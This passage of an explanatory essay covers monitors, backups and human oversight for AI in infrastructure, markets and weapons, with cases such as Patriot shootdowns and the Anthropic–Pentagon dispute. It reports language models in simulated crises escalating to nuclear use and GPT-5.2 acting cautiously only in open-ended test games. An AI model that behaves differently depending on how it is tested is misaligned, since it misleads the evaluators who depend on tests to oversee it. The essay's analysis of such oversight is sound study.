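The method has already saved pilots who lost control of their aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision system, which works without information about why the pilot has stopped flying, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

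The designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots may switch off a system that interferes with them, and one pilot thought a single needless intervention would probably be enough. In tests, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers then counted an intervention as justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up. An AI system's owner can likewise get annoyed by needless interventions and switch off its monitor.

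The best-known case of AI controlling an industrial plant is the cooling of Google's data centres. Google's AI company DeepMind had built a system that recommended settings, which operators applied by hand. In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that the AI was making the changes itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety constraints.

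The AI discarded any action it was not confident about. Software checked each instruction against constraints the operators had written, and the data centre's own control system then checked it again. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary automatic rules. They also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed, even though this reduced the savings.

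The energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Nobody had predicted this, but a prediction wasn't necessary because the colder water was within the limits. A later trial by Luo and colleagues (2022) in two commercial buildings saved 9% and 13%.

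Cooling is a favourable case because temperatures change over minutes, sensors measure nearly everything that matters, and the plant had run on ordinary rules for years before it used AI. Few of the systems that worry Wolfram have all three advantages.

### AI with proved safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI in general. Developers of dangerous systems would have to supply a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. For the tank, the world model is the flow rate and the closing time, the specification is "never above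 100", and the proof is one line of arithmetic.

They do not require anyone to understand the AI itself. For a self-driving car, they suggest a full set of driving rules for the conditions the designers had in mind, and a smaller set of essential rules that a backup system keeps to when the car is outside those conditions. Monitors would check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still held. In the tank example, the monitor would be a flow meter that raises an alarm above 2 units a minute.

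Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated and chaotic for anyone to model adequately.

They first point out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will also meet it in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but this lower bound falls quickly. With one step a second and an ε of one in a million, it is about 92% for a day and 7% for thirty days. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. It is also unclear how anyone would establish ε for situations that have never occurred.

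Their second reply is that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous AI could also succeed by correcting its course often, as expert pinball players do, and its success wouldn't give anyone a model accurate enough for a proof. A backup controller can also correct its course often, so it may need to predict only the next few minutes.

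Dalrymple and colleagues note that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because someone who reads the assumption "inflow never exceeds 2" can ask whether it holds when a water main bursts. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and people may trust a proof more than its assumptions justify.

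People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the safety proof to hold in every case. This works for a car, which can slow down to allow for a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment. It works much less well for a chatbot, because some reader might do something terrible after any message. A chatbot that had to be safe for every possible reader couldn't say anything.

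Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) takes the objection further. It argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

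Progress since 2024 has mostly come on problems that require modelling only a small part of the world. Claude's proofs about software libraries required only a model of a processor and its memory, and Jäger and colleagues used only a model of how a robot moves. These results are useful, but they don't bring a proof about a central bank much closer. For infrastructure, the proposal looks most promising for single pieces of equipment whose physics engineers already know well.

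### When stopping is not safe

If overflowing is the only danger, closing the valve leaves the water tank in a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. But if the tank supplies a hospital that uses 1 unit a minute, a tank at 94 units will be empty about an hour and a half after the valve closes. In that case the backup has to keep the level between two limits, so it must keep operating the valve.

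Hobbs and colleagues describe how designers plan safe backups for different vehicles. A car or a helicopter can usually come to rest somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup may fly it in circles in clear airspace. This is only a temporary measure because the fuel will run out, so the aeroplane also needs a way to land. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that keeps them apart without using any fuel.

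A power grid is even harder to keep safe, because supply has to match demand from second to second and switching everything off is the disaster that operators want to prevent. Even small protective steps can add up to a large failure. On 28 April 2025, the voltage in the Spanish grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected to avoid damage. This was sensible for each plant, but some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Within seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and the Spanish operator needed until the early hours of the next day to restore its transmission network.

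OpenAI's rule that its research models stop if the central control system fails would therefore be a bad rule for an AI that runs a grid. The backup there has to be another controller that can do the whole job, even if less efficiently. The need for such a backup also limits what the AI may do when nothing has failed. Suppose an AI can run power lines much closer to their capacity than human operators can. If the operators are the backup, the safe set contains only the conditions they could handle, and the monitor has to keep the AI within it, which may rule out much of the saving that made the AI attractive.

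### Trading failures and circuit breakers

Financial markets have had fast, automatic controllers for longer than most infrastructure has. Two of the best-known failures of these controllers involved programs much simpler than today's AI agents.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The two booksellers' pricing rules produced the same sort of feedback. The cause of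 the crash is still disputed, and prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

A five-second pause in trading ended the fall in the futures. The exchange's software stopped trading because the orders already waiting would have moved the price further than a preset limit. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover once trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such protection at the time. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less.

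A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall at any time stops trading for the rest of the day. Separate rules keep the price of each share within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. An exchange can apply these rules using only current and earlier prices, without forecasting trades or finding out who is selling and why.

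A halted market is only roughly a safe state, because people who need cash can't sell. A halt can also change how people behave before it begins, whereas water in a tank doesn't flow faster because it is near a limit. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the limit shut them in. The regulator then suspended it.

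Market-wide circuit breakers also do little to protect a firm from its own faulty program. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held an old, unused function, which the new orders accidentally switched on. While handling 212 customer orders, the server made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

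Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the trouble began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. The old function then ran on those servers too, and the losses grew. Nobody had checked that the previous version was a safe backup, although returning to it seemed cautious.

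A cap on Knight's own purchases would have worked much better. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. A monitor that kept a running total could have enforced the limit without anyone having to predict what the faulty server would buy next.

### Rules for critical infrastructure

Official guidance on AI in infrastructure follows similar reasoning. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic systems. The document advises the owners of such equipment and has no legal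 force of its own.

CISA's clearest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent false information. It expects simpler predictive models to be used close to the machinery, for example to detect faults early, and language models and agents to be used mostly in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. It prefers that the plant send data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This restricts the AI's access to the plant, much as leaving a tool out of an agent's permissions restricts what the agent can do.

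Where AI controls equipment, CISA advises owners to limit how much it does without a person involved, and to make sure that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also set thresholds for making that switch. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason not to rely on operators alone. Even an operator who notices a problem may not have time to act.

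Two of the risks on CISA's list could weaken the backup. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, which would shrink the safe set even though the equipment is the same. Changes to a plant can also make a model of it less accurate over time. If an owner enlarges a supply pipe and forgets to update the threshold of 94, the threshold no longer fits the plant, as also happens when a main bursts.

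The European Union has binding rules for AI in critical infrastructure, but they don't apply yet. Under its AI Act, AI systems count as high-risk if their makers intend them as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The obligations for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

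The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. An AI that decided when to shut the valve would therefore be a safety component, while one that fills the tank efficiently probably would not.

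That division makes sense if the tank has a sound backup, because safety then depends on the backup and not on the AI that fills the tank. Without a backup it makes much less sense, since only the AI keeps the tank from overflowing, whatever its provider intended. The draft guidelines on classification set further conditions, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as "a narrow gateway" into the high-risk category.

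The Act requires that the people overseeing systems that count as high-risk can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state. The operator of a tank can meet this requirement with a valve, but the operator of a power grid would first have to build a second controller able to take over running the grid.

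## Weapons, predictability and human judgement

A weapon's failure rate on a test range is a poor guide to its failure rate in combat, because an enemy will look for ways to break whatever conditions its engineers assumed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites hacking, false signals to sensors and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems as reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

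Mistakes with weapons also can't be undone, whereas Replit's customer could hope to recover a database. Holding fire is safe for a drone looking for a target, but not for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

### What an attacker has to foresee

A military commander has a legal duty to foresee what an attack will do, whereas the owner of a file server would simply like to know what an agent will do. Under the law of war, commanders may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also do everything feasible to check their targets, and must call off an attack if a target turns out to be unlawful.

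The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. The user does not choose which tank it strikes, or when and where.

In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a decision after that. At that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active.

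This is a legal form of bounding. The user doesn't have to predict which target the weapon will hit, as long as everything that could trigger it is a lawful target. This condition is feasible to meet for a weapon that reacts only to the signature of an enemy submarine, since a merchant ship is unlikely to match it. It is much harder to meet for a weapon triggered by the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers have borrowed, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind.

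People who may lawfully be attacked are even harder to identify with sensors. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to fire it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses legal protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons, and sensors can't detect that motive. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, in places without civilians. It would also require limits on the time, area and number of strikes, and a person able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

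A runtime monitor could enforce some of these limits exactly, such as a ban on firing outside a certain square of sea or after two o'clock. But a ban on firing at anyone who is surrendering requires judgement, so a monitor enforcing it would depend on the same kind of fallible classifier as the weapon.

### Unpredictable mechanisms and unknown targets

A landmine is about as predictable as a machine can be, because enough weight on its plate sets it off. The person who lays it still doesn't know who will step on it or in which year.

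A missile can have the opposite problem. Suppose an officer picks the building and the minute, but a neural network steers the missile and occasionally turns it towards something else for reasons nobody can work out. The officer knows the intended target, time and place, but the steering mechanism makes the result uncertain. A drone that uses a neural network to search for its own targets can be unpredictable in both ways.

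When a weapon's target is the only unknown, controlling the conditions in which it is used can help. A 1996 agreement required fences, monitoring and limits on how long certain mines stay active. Most states later decided that this was not enough for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty banning them. So a weapon with a completely predictable mechanism can still harm the wrong people if its users cannot control what triggers it.

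Restricting a weapon's surroundings helps less when its mechanism is opaque, because nobody can list everything that might trigger it, so nobody can check every possible strike. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It considers a weapon already unlawful if its users can't understand, predict or explain its output, and is especially concerned about weapons that go on learning after launch. In May 2021, it called for new rules expressly prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

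The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what "sufficiently" means. Gunners can't predict where a particular shell will land, but they know from test firings roughly how widely shells scatter, and they can judge from that whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC argues that people can forecast the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. But reliance on probabilities can't be the whole objection, or it would also apply to artillery. A better objection is that the enemy may be able to change how a swarm behaves, but can't alter the physics that determines how shells scatter. A ban would therefore need a standard for testing weapons against people who are trying to fool them, which the ICRC's proposal doesn't supply.

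The difficulty in both problems is knowing what the sensors will detect. Computational irreducibility contributes little, because a mine does hardly any computation and the missile's network may be shallow enough for a computer to run in a fraction of a second.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

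People under stress also misread information that their machines have recorded correctly. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who believed they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

If autonomous weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians, banning them would lead to more deaths. The duty to take precautions might even require a commander to use them, since it includes choosing the weapon that minimises harm to civilians where feasible. The ICRC points out that the same duty may instead require a commander to choose an ordinary weapon because it lets a person intervene before the strike.

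This argument is about what machines might achieve, and there is little public evidence of how today's weapons compare with soldiers in real combat. A lower error rate also might not reduce harm if it comes with more attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 2 attacks out of 100, and a machine does so in 1 out of 100. If the machine is so cheap and safe for its owners that they make 300 attacks instead of 100, it wrongly hits civilians in 3 attacks, compared with 2 for the soldiers.

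Errors by autonomous weapons are also likely to come in clusters. A thousand drones running the same model might all mistake the same kind of ambulance for a troop carrier on the same morning, which a thousand soldiers would not do. A soldier who has doubts can also refuse an order, and a court can put a soldier on trial.

The case for autonomy seems strong for defending ships against missiles, where the targets are objects and people react too slowly. Militaries have used autonomous systems for this purpose for years. The case is weakest for hunting people in a town. Arkin's comparison is fair in principle, but anyone who relies on it should have to provide error rates measured against opponents who are trying to cause errors.

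### The American directive and the UN talks

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued in January 2023), calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise this judgement when deciding where and for how long to use the weapon, and does not have to approve each shot.

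The rest of the directive is largely about predictability. Developers have to show through realistic testing that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent case. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review.

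A department can rewrite its own directive, which is one reason many governments want a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty at the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement. The members instead gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an "international instrument" and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

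At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia's argument has some force, because the ICRC derives most of its proposals from existing law. But states disagree about what that law implies, and the ICRC wants a treaty largely to settle the disagreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

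The Swiss president of the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the subject again at the UN Security Council three days after the conference ended. Her statement, *ICRC president*, opposed any weapon that puts fighting beyond human control. For at least two more years, then, the only binding international rules will be the general ones that states interpret differently.

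### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Many proposals for military AI rely on a person to approve each attack. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system provides some of the best evidence on how well this works under pressure. Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them automatically and launch missiles at those that seem hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

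In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

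The crew had few ways to check what the screen showed. The Tornado did not respond to the signal requesting identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed.

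On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White. By then, units were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw the apparent missile ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

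The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. It suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 batteries observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal mistakes in several million observations is a failure rate below one in a million, which few tests would have detected.

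Human judgement may still prevent some mistakes. Nobody recorded how many wrong classifications other crews noticed and ignored, and the shootings also involved faulty equipment and poor communications. But the crew in Kuwait approved a wrong classification because they had a minute to think, little information beyond what the machine gave them, and training that encouraged them to believe it.

### Language models in simulated crises

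Patriot classifies objects with software that its engineers wrote for that purpose. Language models could advise on much broader decisions, such as whether to retaliate, and researchers have begun to test them in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

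At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side threatened a larger nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but when there was a deadline it escalated sharply near the end and won three-quarters of the games. A tester who used only open-ended games would have called it cautious, although real crises have deadlines that nobody chose in advance.

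*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues, measured how much five models' free-form answers differed in meaning when each model was given the same crisis repeatedly. All five were inconsistent enough to recommend substantively different responses. At a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning often produced more variation than random sampling did, so an officer who asks for advice twice in slightly different words might get two different plans.

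Models also differ in what they recommend. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the models often recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. A government that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change the advice it receives on going to war.

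These results don't show that AI would start a nuclear war. Payne's sample is small, the games gave the models a detailed menu of nuclear options, and no human players took part for comparison. The models may also have acted differently because they were playing a game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and changes to the scenario could make the models more aggressive. All the models in these experiments are now old. The sensitivity to wording and deadlines is more worrying than any single escalation rate, because it makes a rate measured in one scenario a poor guide to what a model would do in the next crisis.

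### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whether language models are reliable enough for weapons became a practical dispute in early 2026. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under a $200 million contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that the company had relaxed its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans.

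In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed, according to America Magazine. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It complained that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, 2026).

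Anthropic said in its statement that it objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. It did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. It called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the AI systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

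Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, denied that it wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon said it was concerned about control over its own tools. Hegseth wanted models without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

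The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide about them. American policy allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled them out. A general who plans an operation around a model also has a legitimate reason to want assurance that its supplier won't disable it halfway through. Neither side published a measured error rate for the kind of targeting work in dispute. In general tests, an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. This lends some support to Anthropic's claim, but the tests don't measure performance in combat.

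On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged two separate designations in court, and a federal judge in California set one aside on 27 August. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

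On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law. The majority held that the law covers a supplier that might restrict a product's function, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, not a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

Anthropic told the court that it has no "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". These changes between versions are a problem for any military that builds weapons on commercial models. The ICRC holds that a change to how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new legal review. A military that wants the latest model therefore has to repeat its tests and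 reviews with every version, and one that keeps an old model for predictability will fall behind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged from earlier cases that a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

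### The school in Minab

Two days after Anthropic's refusal, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the American military choose targets and strike more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

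Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026), Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

The deaths and the military's use of Maven in the campaign are well established. Public evidence has not established whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, whether either processed the outdated information, or what the people who approved the strike checked. The strike is therefore not good evidence that an AI system behaved unpredictably. If an old record still listed the building as military, a careful analyst or a predictable program could have made the same mistake.

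Maven is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because it helps people choose targets and does not attack them itself. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would therefore not have applied to it, and the safeguard in this case was human approval.

### What human approval adds

A person who approves an attack only has to judge the target the AI system has proposed, not predict what the system will do. This is an advantage over launching a weapon that will choose its own target later, but only if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

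Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 2% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 10 wrong targets remain instead of 20. If they see only the records that led to the system's mistakes, they may catch none and approve all 20 strikes. Reviewers most need information of their own, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone nearby.

They also need time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock could spend about 29 minutes on each, which may be enough to look at a new photograph but not to have one taken. Planners have more time if they prepare targets long before a war, but the information can go out of date before the strike.

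Operators' excessive trust in a system is harder to fix than a shortage of time. When a system is right 98 times out of 100, agreeing with it is usually the correct decision, and people get used to agreeing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, using an aircraft identification task. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, but the Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the system.

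An army could measure how much its reviewers contribute. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and record how many the staff spot. Officers could similarly slip known mistakes into a list of proposed targets, with strikes on them blocked. If reviewers approved nearly all of these mistakes, the army would know that their approval was a formality.

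Approval also makes someone responsible, which the law of war requires. But it is unfair to blame a person who had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

When an operator has only a minute to decide, human judgement is more useful earlier, when people can take days to choose the area, the hours, the types of target and the conditions under which a weapon may fire. Long before the Tornado came into range, an officer could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and narrowed the classification rules to match.
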